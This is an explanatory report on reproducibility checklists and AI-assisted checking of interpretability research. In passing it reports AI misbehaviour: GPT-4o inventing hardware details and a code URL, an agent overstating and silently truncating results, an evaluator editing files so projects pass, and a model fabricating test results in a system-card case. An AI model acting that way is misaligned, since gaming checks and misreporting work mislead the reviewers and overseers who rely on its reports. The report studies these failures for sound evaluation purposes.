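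The complaint about strictness seems fair. Every submission got "needs improvement" on at least 8 of the 15 questions, and more than half got it on 12 or more. Warnings this common don't help authors decide what to fix first or help a conference pick out papers for closer inspection. Babker (2026) warns in *AI-assisted peer review* that automated checks can shift work from reviewers to authors, who have to deal with the false alarms.

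Many of the changes were to the form rather than the research. In the survey, 14 authors planned to improve their justifications, while six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers a second time, after rewriting at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications were at least twice as long as before. NeurIPS authors append the form to the paper, so a fuller justification can help a reviewer, but it is not evidence of better experiments. The authors had volunteered, and there was no comparison group, so some might have made the same changes without the assistant.

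Medical researchers have measured how accurately language models judge a paper's reporting. In *Using Large Language Models to Assess the Consistency of Randomized Controlled Trials*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) had six models from OpenAI and Anthropic score 41 trials of medical AI on 11 items from CONSORT-AI. The best model, a version of GPT-4, matched the human ratings from an earlier review 86.5% of the time, and the worst, a version of GPT-3.5, matched them 61.9% of the time.

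Accuracy varied much more between items than between models. On average, the six models agreed with the review more than 80% of the time on whether a paper stated what the AI was for, how the researchers obtained its input data, what output it produced, and how that output contributed to medical decisions. They agreed 48.8% of the time on whether the paper stated which input data were eligible, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The best model's agreement ranged from 26.8% to 100% depending on the item. The lowest score is well below what guessing would produce on a yes-or-no question, so the model and the reviewers probably interpreted that item differently.

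People disagreed about the items too. Luo and colleagues rated the same trials themselves, and their agreement with the earlier review had a kappa of 0.65. The best model matched their ratings 81.6% of the time. These models date from early 2024 and current ones would probably do better, but a better model still can't determine what an ambiguous item means.

Overall accuracy can also make a checker look more useful than it is. If authors report an item in nine papers out of ten, a checker that always outputs "reported" will be right 90% of the time and miss every omission. Before relying on a checker, a journal should find out what share of omissions it catches.

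### When AI writes the answers

Authors can also use AI to rewrite their checklist answers. Goldberg and colleagues tested what would happen if a conference used their assistant to enforce the checklist. They had a second model, GPT-4o, rewrite the authors' justifications without changing the papers. It had three attempts at each answer, could see the assistant's feedback, and kept the best-scoring version. The researchers then rescored the chosen versions to avoid counting a single lucky score as success. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions.

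Some of the rewritten answers were false. GPT-4o described computer hardware that neither the paper nor the original answer mentioned, and made up a web address for the code. The assistant gave these answers full marks, even though it could have checked the hardware against the paper it had.

One defence against box-ticking is to ask for a specific result, which few careless authors would invent. This defence is weaker when authors use a language model to fill in the checklist, because the model may invent a result and an author in a hurry may submit it without noticing.

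A stricter checker could ask for the sentence in the paper that supports each answer and confirm that it exists. This would have exposed the invented hardware. But an author could have AI add the same claim to the paper so that it matches the form. Someone would have to look at the code, data or experiment records to find out whether the claim is true.

### Running the code

Bai and colleagues built MechEvalAgent, a system for this purpose, and tested it on interpretability research. It runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. For each project, it receives the research plan, the final report, the code and data, and a guide to the code. It answers a list of yes-or-no questions about three things.

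| What it evaluates | Examples of what a project must do to pass |
|---|---|
| Coherence | The conclusions match the recorded results; the code follows the plan; the main results include a measure of uncertainty |
| Reproducibility | The code runs and computes what the researchers describe; a rerun gives results within 5% of those reported |
| Generality | The finding holds for at least one example in a new model and one in new data; any new method also works on a similar task |

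For the rerun, an agent repeats the experiments without seeing the report, so it can't copy the expected results. Another agent then compares the two sets of results.

The test covered 30 projects. In ten, an AI agent tried to replicate known findings, including the name-prediction circuit in GPT-2 small. In another ten, an AI agent investigated open questions, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were published research projects written by people. MechEvalAgent evaluated each project three times, and a project passed an item only if it passed all three times.

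More than 90% of the projects failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80% failed at least one on coherence. The reproducibility failures do not mean that 90% of the findings were irreproducible, because a project could fail if one block of code crashed, even if a later block fixed the problem, or if the code repeated itself. The most common coherence failure was more serious, as 80% of the projects, including all 20 by AI agents, did not properly report the uncertainty in their main results.

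Some failures would have been hard to find by reading the report. In one project, an AI agent studied how a model completes acronyms and reported a correlation of 0.66 between the circuit's output and the full model's. The rerun gave 0.72, outside the 5% tolerance. The original code had used only the first 20 examples, and this wasn't stated in the report. The rerun used the full dataset, as the plan required. The human judge had found no problem with this project.

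The 5% rule was useful here, but it is crude. A correlation of 0.66 from 20 independent examples has a 95% interval of roughly 0.31 to 0.85, so a second sample could easily give 0.72 by chance. The more important discovery was that the agent had left out most of the data without saying so. When the code and data are identical and nothing is random, even a 1% difference needs explaining. A tolerance based on the expected random variation would suit both cases better than a fixed percentage.

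In another project, an AI agent trying to replicate the name-prediction circuit wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis. But the agent's circuit had scored −4.2% of the full model's performance, which means the circuit slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion from its training data. Anyone who compared the agent's conclusion with the recorded score could have caught the contradiction without running the code.

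### How far to trust the evaluator

Three of the paper's authors judged the same projects with the same list, one person per project. MechEvalAgent agreed with them on more than 80% of items. A program that passed everything would probably have agreed with them about 80% of the time too, because roughly three-quarters of MechEvalAgent's verdicts were passes and the human judges recorded even fewer failures.

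The number of failures found is a better test. The human judges found 87, and MechEvalAgent found 67 of these, or 77%. It also reported 51 that the judges had not. If all 51 were real, MechEvalAgent found 118 of the 138 known failures, and the judges found 87. If none were real, more than 40% of the failures it reported were false alarms. Most of the 51 were probably real, because the judges gave its assessments an average rating above 4.7 out of 5 after reading them. But the judges were rating their own system, and some disagreements were about what a checklist item meant. For example, the judges and MechEvalAgent agreed on whether code was redundant in only 30–40% of projects.

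Bai and colleagues also tried evaluators that could read the report or the code but not run anything. Agreement with the human judges fell to about 45%. This is evidence that running the code helps, but the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because an evaluator that can't run the code has no good way to tell whether it runs. When these evaluators couldn't tell, they tended to mark projects as failing.

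MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to check an AI-generated project and about an hour to check a human-written one, whereas people took 2.2 hours per project on average and 3.35 hours for the human-written ones.

A journal would also have to guard against the evaluator's mistakes. In early runs, the evaluator sometimes edited the researchers' files so that a project would pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions, file restrictions and a record of every change mostly solved the problem. But the evaluator still sometimes altered code it was supposed to run unchanged, and it tended to resolve unclear cases in the project's favour.

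The test of generality is lenient because the evaluator has up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or dataset and needs only one successful example. If a finding held in only one model in three, an evaluator that tried three models at random would still pass it about 70% of the time. A pass therefore shows only that the finding isn't unique to the original model. Listing every model the evaluator tried and the result for each would be more useful for a checklist.

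### Testing a claim without the original code

An AI system can also design its own experiment. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans and carries out interpretability studies. The researchers gave it the main claims of 16 recent papers, but not the papers or their code. They gave the same task to Claude Code and to an earlier system, AI Scientist.

Three human experts and two language models scored the attempts on their use of data, experimental design, execution and analysis. The experts gave Mechanist between 83.3% and 92.2% on these four measures, about 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code and 31 to 38 more than AI Scientist. The language models also ranked Mechanist first, though by smaller margins. Results varied by subject, and the experts gave Mechanist only 67.4% for papers on safety.

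These scores measure how well the systems did the work, not how many of the 16 claims held up. A careful experiment that contradicted the original paper could still score well if the system plausibly explained the difference. That is a reasonable way to compare AI systems, but a journal would want to know how often Mechanist confirms true claims and rejects false ones. Testing it on both well-established findings and known errors would measure this.

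A replication can also fail because of how the checker ran it. One study required a particular method for finding the direction in which to steer a model. Mechanist used that method, but Claude Code substituted another and tried only one steering strength. If steering had failed after those changes, the original claim could still have been true. An AI system that reports a failed replication should list every change it made to the method.

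### What a successful check can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing the form with the paper | The paper contains the information that the authors say it does | False information that appears in both |
| Rerunning the code | The code produces the reported results | A flawed design, or experiments that the authors left out |
| Running a new experiment | The result does not depend on the original code and data | A false assumption behind both experiments |

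Rerunning the code can't by itself show that a causal conclusion follows from the result, because a probe that detects exam layout or a patch that works through a dormant pathway will give the same result every time. Even a new experiment may repeat the mistake if it uses the same kind of prompt or patch.

AI systems can help check causal claims once somebody has worked out what to test, but noticing a flaw that nobody has described is harder. After Devbunova showed that layout could distort a probe's results, an agent could rewrite the prompts for any similar study and measure the effect. It could also recalculate a circuit's faithfulness under three ablation methods.

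### Judging research quality

Current evidence on how well AI systems judge research comes mostly from proposals, not finished studies. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduced a benchmark that tests whether models can identify which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher preferred. Its 92 pairs are relatively clear cases, because the researcher was strongly confident about both proposals and rated one at least two points higher out of five. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. Researchers agreed only 53% of the time before discussing the proposals and without any filtering for confidence.

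The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, and the others scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, the 95% interval for Fable 5's score is about 50% to 70%. The team tested models released over most of a year, and apart from Fable 5, even the newer ones did not clearly beat guessing.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers in *TASTE* spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and pointed out that Fable 5 wrote little and apparently could not search the web. Researchers and models might both do better with more time. The benchmark also tests judgments about which project looks more promising, which is partly a matter of taste. A model could be poor at this but good at finding a missing control.

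The models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, even though they saw the same instructions as the researchers, which said not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points, though on only 18 pairs. A model that checks completed checklists may likewise reward an answer for fitting the question well, which AI-written answers do well.

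*SoundnessBench* (2026) tests a skill closer to what a reviewer needs, which is telling sound proposals from unsound ones. With a standard prompt, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B accepted every proposal that experts considered sound but recognised only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 55.6% of the unsound proposals but rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. Llama-3.3-70B is an older model, but the result is a reason to test any AI reviewer on work with known flaws before trusting its approval.

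Evidence on finished papers is also discouraging, though dated. Babker cites a comparison of GPT-4 with human reviewers of 20 medical articles, in which GPT-4 fully agreed with 6.7% of the reviewers' 720 comments and partly agreed with another 12.8%. Agreement was especially low on methods. Human reviewers also differ in the points they raise, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. Still, these studies give no good reason to let a model decide whether a paper's conclusion follows from its evidence.

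### Whether authors would still need a checklist

If an AI system can read and run a paper's code, authors may not need to report everything themselves. The system can get the random seed, ablation method and tie-breaking rule from the code, probably more accurately than an author filling in a form from memory. A conference could have the system complete these checklist items and ask the authors to correct any errors.

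The published code doesn't show how many features the team looked at before choosing one, which experiments they deleted, or which models the claim is supposed to cover. Authors would still have to report these facts, and a checker would need the team's full experiment logs to verify some of the answers.

A checker also needs to know what the researchers meant to do. In the acronym project, using 20 examples was a discrepancy only because the plan called for the whole dataset. Without a plan or a checklist answer for comparison, an evaluator might have rerun the same 20 examples, got 0.66 again and passed the project.

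A good checklist is therefore more useful when an AI system can run the paper's code, because the system can test the answers. For example, the hypothetical team that reported 88% faithfulness stated its assumption that the result did not depend on mean ablation. An AI system with the code could try resample ablation and report that faithfulness fell to 55% before the paper was published. Answers would need to be specific enough to test, ideally with the expected number and the file that produces it.

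Checking every paper would also make false answers riskier for authors. But if editors only asked for corrections, a system that exposed half of the false ticks would still fall short of the 60% needed in the earlier example. Editors would need a stronger penalty, and they should not impose one based only on an AI system's finding.

Suppose 10 papers in 100 contain a false answer, and the system flags half of these and 10% of the rest. It will flag 14 papers, nine of them wrongly. Rejecting all 14 would be unfair, but an editor could check them by hand in far less time than all 100. The editor should also check a few papers the system passed, because otherwise nobody would learn about the five false answers it missed.

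## Checklists at machine learning conferences

Lin and Liu addressed their proposal to conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. NeurIPS first required a reproducibility checklist in 2019, and conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, followed in 2020. The conferences' records cover thousands of papers, but nobody assigned the requirement at random, so the records are weaker evidence than the medical trials of whether a checklist changes anything.

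### The NeurIPS checklist of 2019

*Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes how the conference introduced its checklist. Authors had to complete it when they submitted a paper in May and again with the final version in October. They answered "yes", "no" or "not applicable" to each question and could add a comment.

Researchers answered "yes" for 97% of submissions when asked whether the paper clearly described its method. They marked error bars as not applicable for 36% of submissions, even though they said for 89% that they had described how they ran their experiments. At least a quarter of the submissions must therefore have included experiments for which the researchers thought error bars were irrelevant.

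Some checklist answers were probably wrong. About 40% of authors said they had provided code at submission, but only 71.5% of those papers had at least one reviewer who confirmed it. Reviewers may have overlooked the code in some of the others.

NeurIPS also adopted a policy of expecting, but not requiring, code release for accepted papers on new algorithms. The share of papers with code in the final version rose from less than 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. ICML had reached 67% earlier in 2019 by encouraging authors to submit code and promising to consider it in decisions. Code release was rising quickly under more than one policy, so the checklist's own contribution is unknown.

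Thirty-four percent of reviewers said the checklist answers had helped them evaluate a paper. Reviewers reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255 and that it helped in 1,315. Pineau and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that papers had improved, and listed the accuracy of authors' answers as one of the open questions.

### The NLP checklist

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied the checklist forms from four conferences held in 2020 and 2021. The conferences received 13,655 submissions, and the study covered the 10,405 that weren't withdrawn or rejected without review. Authors had to say whether their paper contained each piece of information, but they didn't have to include it. The conferences showed the answers to reviewers but not to readers of the published papers.

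The researchers compared the answers for accepted papers with an earlier study that checked 50 papers from 2018 by hand. Eight of the ten comparable items were more common after the checklist. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the later figures come from authors' reports on their own papers. If authors overstated other items as much as NeurIPS authors seem to have overstated code, an item actually reported in half of the papers would appear to be in 70% of them. Reporting may also have been improving without the checklist, and a sample of 50 papers has a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points.

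After that, the answers changed little. Excluding items whose wording had changed and a conference that allowed blank answers, no item differed by more than 6.6 points between conferences. Magnusson and colleagues interpret this as a stall after an initial improvement. But a year is a short time, and authors' own answers may not reflect small changes in their papers.

Of the reviewers who rated the checklist at two of the conferences, 17.0% found it "very useful", 59.9% "somewhat useful" and 23.2% "not useful". These ratings aren't directly comparable with the much lower 34% at NeurIPS, because the NLP reviewers had a middle option and NeurIPS reviewers could answer that they hadn't read the checklist.

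The form also suited some research poorly. About 22% of authors answered "not applicable" to every question on hyperparameters, the settings researchers choose before training a model. Some commented that they had not trained a model. Many interpretability researchers would be in the same position, because they study models that somebody else trained.

### Why "yes" answers go with acceptance

At the NLP conferences, papers with more "yes" answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. Many of the answers at NeurIPS showed the same pattern. The pattern would appear even if the checklist had no effect, so it does not show that the checklist led authors to write better papers.

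Suppose 500 papers come from careful teams, which report 15 checklist items each, and reviewers accept 50% of them. Another 500 come from less careful teams, which report 10 items each, and reviewers accept 30%. The papers that report five more items have an acceptance rate 20 percentage points higher, but every team might write the same paper and get the same decision if the conference dropped the checklist. Since every submission included a checklist, there is no group without one to test this against.

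NLP papers that presented new data were about 5 percentage points less likely to be accepted than other papers, even though most of their authors said they had described how they collected it. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that reviewers value work on models more than work on data.

In 664 submissions, authors ticked "yes" to every question, and each conference accepted these submissions at a rate 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Reviewers therefore do not seem to have simply counted the "yes" answers. Many of these authors were probably trying to finish the form as quickly as possible.

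Acceptance is also a poor measure of reliability. NLP reviewers scored papers that linked to code 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale, yet papers with and without code were accepted at nearly the same rate. When NeurIPS sent a tenth of its 2014 submissions to two separate groups of reviewers, one group rejected 57% of the papers the other accepted.

### The rules in 2026

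The major venues now have quite different requirements. The ICLR rules below are for the 2027 conference, which took submissions in September 2026. The ACL venues are the Association for Computational Linguistics conferences, which share a reviewing service called ACL Rolling Review.

| Venue | What authors must complete | Some grounds for rejection without review | Who sees the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
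| NeurIPS 2026 | 16 questions, each with a short justification | Leaving out the checklist | Reviewers and chairs, then readers of accepted papers |
| ICML 2026 | A statement on the work's impact; the call for papers includes no reproducibility checklist | Breaking the rules on length, format or anonymity | Reviewers and readers, as part of the paper |
| ICLR 2027 | A statement on the use of AI; a reproducibility statement is optional | Excess length, or revealing the authors' names | Reviewers and the public, as part of the paper |
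| ACL venues | A checklist on ethics and reproducibility, with section numbers or reasons | Misleading answers, or "yes" to everything | Reviewers, and readers of accepted papers at EMNLP 2025 |

The NeurIPS checklist has gained one question since Goldberg and colleagues tested their AI assistant on it. Under its instructions, answering "no" is generally not a reason for rejection, although reviewers will look unfavourably on a "no" about reproducibility. "N/A" can mean either that a question does not apply or that the information is not available, so readers need the justification to know whether a team had no random seed to report or failed to record one.

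It is also unclear how much checking takes place. According to the form, the conference will ask reviewers to use the checklist as one factor in their evaluation, but in its handbook NeurIPS only tells them to "feel free" to use it.

ICML requires an impact statement but supplies two sentences that authors may copy word for word if they have nothing particular to discuss. It encourages authors to submit code and says it will take reproducibility into account, but reviewers don't have to open the code or even the appendices. The review form covers the soundness of the claims and the discussion of limitations, so a reviewer could point out a missing control without a checklist.

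ICLR recommends a paragraph that directs readers to the details they would need to reproduce the work. It requires authors to disclose AI use, and the paper template contains sample wording. In November 2025, ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers whose authors had used language models extensively without saying so. ICLR (2026) later explained that it enforced this largely by spotting reviews that a model had probably written and references to publications that don't exist. A fake reference is easy to prove, but a false statement about how many features a team searched would leave no comparable evidence in the paper.

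The ACL venues have the strictest rules on how authors answer. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, authors who answer "yes" must give the section where the information appears, and those who answer "no" must explain why. An honest "no" with a reason is acceptable. Since December 2024, ACL Rolling Review has been able to reject a paper for a carelessly completed form, including one with "yes" to questions that don't apply. A simple comparison of the share of all-"yes" forms before and after that date would help show whether the risk of rejection made authors answer more carefully.

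Conferences also differ in whether authors can fix an omission before the decision. The check at *BMJ Open* relied on authors revising the manuscript and returning it to an editor. NeurIPS and ICML do not accept revised papers during the discussion with reviewers, so authors can add missing details only after acceptance, when they have less reason to comply. ICLR lets authors upload revisions during the discussion, so it would be the easiest of the three to adapt to a journal-style check.

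### An interpretability paper on the NeurIPS form

The hypothetical team from the earlier example could answer the NeurIPS questions truthfully without revealing that the faithfulness of its eight-head circuit falls from 88% to 55% under resample ablation.

| Subject of the question | A truthful answer | What readers still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Limitations | Yes. We studied one model and one kind of sentence. | Whether another pathway could produce the same result |
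| Assumptions and proofs | N/A. The paper has no theorems. | What the causal claim assumes |
| Experimental settings | Yes. See Section 4. | Whether the result survives a different ablation method |
| Statistical significance | Yes. The 95% interval is 86% to 90%. | That the choice of method matters far more than the choice of prompts |
| Computing resources | Yes. The project took 40 hours, and the reported runs took 10. | What the team tried in the other 30 hours |

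The form is of some use here. A good answer on settings would direct readers to the ablation method, and under the guidance on limitations, authors should discuss strong assumptions and what happens if they fail. But the guidance's examples, such as noiseless settings and independent data, come from statistics and theory. A researcher who had never thought about dormant pathways would not learn about them from the form.

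NeurIPS already requires papers to state the full set of assumptions, but only for theoretical results. Extending this requirement to causal claims about a model's internals would be a small change to the checklist. Lin and Liu's coders had difficulty agreeing on what counts as a stated assumption, and the extended requirement would raise the same problem, so the conference would need to give examples of adequate answers.

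Authors also do not have to say which ablation methods they tried, whether they compared their scores with a randomised copy of the model, or how many features they searched before choosing one. The ACL checklist has a useful precedent for the last of these. Under its guidance, authors should report the results of hyperparameter searches, including searches that stopped early or did not produce the best result. A version for mechanistic interpretability could cover the circuits and features that authors examined and dropped.

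The form also has little on how far a mechanism should generalise, beyond general guidance that claims should reflect how far results generalise. Trott distinguishes five ways a component could be "the same" in two models. It could do the same job, sit in a similar position, appear at a similar point in training, connect to other components in a similar way, or occupy a similar region of the space of possible weights. An author who claims that a circuit exists "in language models" could state which of these they expect to hold. For example, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary, so there is little reason to expect head 3 to do the same job after retraining. Checking such a claim need not take much compute for small models, since Trott's study of 36 training runs ran on a laptop.

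### Ways to add mechanistic questions

Conferences and journals can introduce such questions in at least five ways. The hours for manual checks are based on the *BMJ Open* rate of 87 minutes a paper. That rate was for checking eight items in medical trials, and interpretability papers may take longer.

| Option | Who would decide | Who would check | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions in the general form | Programme chairs and the conference's board | Reviewers, if they choose to | 720 hours of authors' time at two minutes each |
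| A form only for mechanistic claims | Programme chairs and the board | Trained assistants or specialist reviewers | 1,450 hours for 1,000 papers |
| A trial at an interpretability workshop | The workshop's organisers | The organisers | 145 hours for 100 papers |
| A rule at a journal such as TMLR | The journal's editors | The editor handling the paper | 145 hours for 100 papers, spread over the year |
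| A badge for verified code | Conference chairs | Volunteers or an AI system | Minutes to confirm that code exists, hours to run it |

Adding questions to the general form would be simplest to administer. In 2019, the programme chairs drafted the NeurIPS code policy and the board approved it, and a change to the checklist could presumably be approved the same way. The figure of 720 hours is based on the number of submissions in 2025, most of which are not about interpretability. Authors whose papers are on other topics would all have to mark the new questions as not applicable, and may stop reading the questions once they get used to doing that. Reviewers would probably treat the new answers much as they treat the existing ones, so this option is close to the unchecked forms that did so little at medical journals.

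A checklist with questions that apply only to certain papers avoids much of that waste. The ACL checklist already has sections that matter only to some papers, such as those with human participants. In 2026, NeurIPS asks authors to choose one of five contribution types and gives reviewers different guidance for each. "Mechanistic claim" could be another type, but authors could avoid the extra questions by choosing "general". The extra questions would be harder to avoid if they depended on a factual question, such as "Did you change a model's activations or weights in order to explain its behaviour?" Studies that only use probes would need a separate factual question.

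The main obstacle is time. Checking 1,000 papers would take 1,450 hours, or 36 weeks of full-time work for one person. ICML gave its reviewers four weeks in 2026, so a conference on that schedule would need nine full-time checkers. It could reduce the work by checking only the papers it planned to accept, and the chairs could make acceptance conditional on authors supplying any missing details. If it planned to accept a quarter of the papers, the check would take about 360 hours. The conference could instead check a random 10% of submissions, which would take 145 hours and still give every author some reason to answer carefully.

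A workshop is a good place to test whether the questions make sense. Two people could independently score the same 100 papers, and the organisers could drop or rewrite any item on which the scorers often disagreed. The second scoring would double the 145 hours. NeurIPS lets authors submit work they have already presented at a workshop without formal proceedings, so a team that learned at the workshop of a missing control could run it before submitting the full paper. But researchers who volunteer for a workshop with extra rules may be unusually careful, and 100 papers are too few to measure an effect on replication.

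The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) takes submissions all year, so an editor could wait for a revision instead of meeting a conference deadline. Checking 100 mechanistic papers a year would take an editor about three hours a week. Pineau and colleagues similarly noted that journals have more room to enforce high standards because their reviews are longer and involve repeated exchanges with authors. But if only one journal required the checks, authors who dislike the rule might send their papers to a conference, leaving the journal mostly with people who already meet it.

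Badges reward authors for something that others can verify. The Association for Computing Machinery has separate badges for papers whose materials are available, whose results others have reproduced, and whose results others have replicated. At NAACL 2022, one of the ACL conferences, 24.3% of papers earned a badge for open-source code, whereas authors claimed to link to code in 45.9% of submissions to the four earlier NLP conferences. The badge was optional, so the gap does not show that the earlier claims were false.

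Checking that a link works takes minutes, but evaluating a project properly takes hours. The people who tested MechEvalAgent needed 3.35 hours for each human-written project, or 335 hours per 100. Conferences could start awarding a badge for availability now, but they should not call it something like "verified research", because working code can still support a mistaken conclusion.

Conferences should probably settle the wording at a workshop first, then introduce a short conditional form and check a random sample. They could then also find out whether the policy works.

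### A randomised test of the requirement

NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its reviewing process, with approval from an ethics board. For 2026 it planned one in which every reviewer could use an AI model on some papers but not on others. A trial of a mechanistic checklist would need a similar setup. Half of the teams would complete the usual form, and the other half would also answer extra questions and have their answers checked.

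The conference should randomise teams instead of papers. A team that submitted three papers and got the new form for one would probably improve all three. Randomising teams makes the trial less precise, because papers from the same team tend to resemble each other. With three papers per team and a correlation of 0.2 between them, the trial would need 1.4 times as many papers (1 + 2 × 0.2) to be as precise as one that randomised papers.

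The timing of the forms matters even more, because ICML and ICLR both collect abstracts five days before the full paper, which is too late to change an experiment. A conference could instead invite teams to register planned projects six months early and assign the forms then. It should also track the projects that never become papers, since a demanding form might discourage some teams from submitting. Teams with the usual form could still find the new questions online, which would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.

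Measuring adherence would be fairly easy. If scores varied from paper to paper as much as in the trial of tailored CONSORT checklists, about 75 papers per group (105 after the adjustment for teams) would give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gain. Scorers should not know which form the authors received. They could also search the code for signs of better research, for example by counting how many teams ran a second ablation method.

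Testing whether checklists improve replication takes many more papers. Detecting a rise in the replication rate from 50% to 60% requires 390 findings per group, or 546 after the adjustment. A conference with 1,000 mechanistic papers could not supply two groups of that size in one year. It could combine two years of papers, or aim only to detect a rise to 65%, which would take about 240 findings per group.

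The replications should cover a random sample of all submissions, including rejected ones, to show whether the new form improves the research or only helps reviewers select it. Suppose each group submits 100 papers, and the findings of half the papers in each group would replicate. With the usual form, reviewers accept 20 papers, of which 10 would replicate. With the new form, honest answers help reviewers spot weak papers, and 14 of the 20 they accept would replicate. The replication rate among accepted papers rises from 50% to 70%, although the experiments are no better. This would still benefit the conference, but the weak papers might be published elsewhere.

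The trial also has to separate findings that fail from papers that are too vague to test. Pineau and colleagues cite an attempt to replicate 255 machine learning papers, which succeeded for 85% of those whose authors helped but only 4% of those whose authors did not reply. Authors who trusted their results may have been more willing to help, but missing details probably explain part of the gap. If replicators worked only from the published papers, the new form could raise the success rate just by making the instructions clearer. In both groups, they could first try from the paper alone, then try again with the authors' code and answers to their questions, and record the two results separately. Someone outside the team should write down the claim and criterion for success before either attempt.

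Volunteers could do some of this work, but the organisers would have to choose the papers. In the 2019 NeurIPS challenge, participants, many of them students doing a course project, picked 173 papers to reproduce, about 12% of those accepted. In its *Instructions & Tutorial for Authors*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, invites people to reproduce ICML 2026 papers with AI agents and publish a log of each attempt. These participants also pick their own papers, and they are likely to prefer those with clear instructions and working code. For a trial, the conference could assign each volunteer a paper at random and have a person check a sample of the agents' verdicts, especially the failures.

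## Adoption by AI companies

A conference can impose a checklist only on papers submitted to it, but AI companies publish much of their interpretability work on their own websites and in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany new models. The companies often study closed models, so outsiders can't examine the activations that their claims describe.

### What companies publish

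Anthropic publishes interpretability research on its own site, Transformer Circuits Thread, including full papers and short notes on unfinished work. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Anthropic's team asks readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Such warnings are easily lost when others cite the work. Barez and colleagues avoid this in their overview of methods by using one colour for formally published work and another for work without peer review.

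Some papers come with enough material for outsiders to test the method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn activations into English. An NLA consists of two language models. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both models for accurate reconstruction.

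The training does not directly reward true descriptions, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge. If an activation comes from a passage about a doctor in Lyon and the NLA describes a doctor in Paris, the reconstruction could still be close because most of the description is right. The researchers checked their case studies with other methods. They also found that AI agents with an NLA did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

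Anthropic released the training code for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), along with NLAs for several open models, and others have started to test them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. It tests how much an NLA's finished explanations depend on the guesses Claude supplies as a starting point for training. In one version, the researchers had Claude express a love of Carthage in its guesses to see whether the NLA would repeat it. *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation*, a forum post, reports that the original method's output is mostly confabulated and proposes a different reward. Its author has an interest in finding a fault to fix, but anyone can check the claim with the released code.

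Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of another Anthropic technique, the Jacobian lens, on an open model. These tests can show how well a method works in general, but not whether a particular readout from a closed Claude model was right.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also publish both open and closed work. Google DeepMind has released sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models, so outsiders can examine the same features as its own researchers. In March 2025, its interpretability team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders to detect harmful requests, and said it would give the method less priority. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) is about features in GPT-4o, a closed model. OpenAI's later work on sparse circuits used small models that it released.

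Lan and colleagues think leading experts' studies benefit from rigorous internal verification that the wider field lacks. They may be right, but readers seldom see the internal reviewers' objections. A company could publish them with the paper, as some journals publish peer reviews.

### Interpretability in a safety assessment

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, uses interpretability to examine how far Anthropic can trust its alignment tests. A model might behave well in a test while hiding its intentions, so Anthropic looked in the model's activations for information that was missing from its words.

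An AI investigator based on Claude read transcripts using an NLA. Claude then grouped the findings into patterns of behaviour, and people reviewed the groups. Anthropic lists ten patterns, such as leaving out a caveat that the model seemed to consider important, or internally representing a user as having approved an action when the user had not. Anthropic concludes that the patterns resemble those in earlier models and do not indicate significant misalignment.

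In one of two worked examples, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and compared two strategies. It wrote that "in my runs v2 wins decisively", although it had no tools for running code. The NLA's descriptions at those words included "never actually ran it in the session".

The transcript alone shows that the model invented the result. The NLA is needed only to support the stronger claim that the model internally represented the result as invented. However, an NLA is built from language models, which can make their own inferences. If the activation showed only that the passage reported test results in a chat without tools, the NLA might have inferred that the result was invented. Researchers could look for independent evidence by training a probe on other fabrications and applying it to this case.

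The other example has some support of this kind. The NLA described a long emotional-support conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned grading. Much later, the model's visible reasoning included a brief passage on whether the scenario was a roleplay or a consistency test.

| What a reader needs to know | What Anthropic reports in this analysis |
|---|---|
| Which version of the model the activations came from | An early snapshot |
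| How Anthropic chose the transcripts | Its monitoring had flagged them as concerning |
| How many transcripts it examined, and how often each pattern appeared | Not stated |
| How often the readouts are wrong | Not stated |
| What human reviewers did | They reviewed the groups and flagged behaviours; the number they rejected is not stated |
| Whether another method agrees | Visible reasoning partly agrees in one example |
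| What finding would have indicated serious misalignment | Not stated |

Without counts, a reader can't tell a common problem from an occasional error in the method. If readouts wrongly suggested hidden awareness in 5% of transcripts, a search of 1,000 transcripts would produce about 50 apparent cases to choose examples from, even if none were real. Counts from flagged transcripts still wouldn't show how common the patterns are in ordinary use, and later training may have changed the model.

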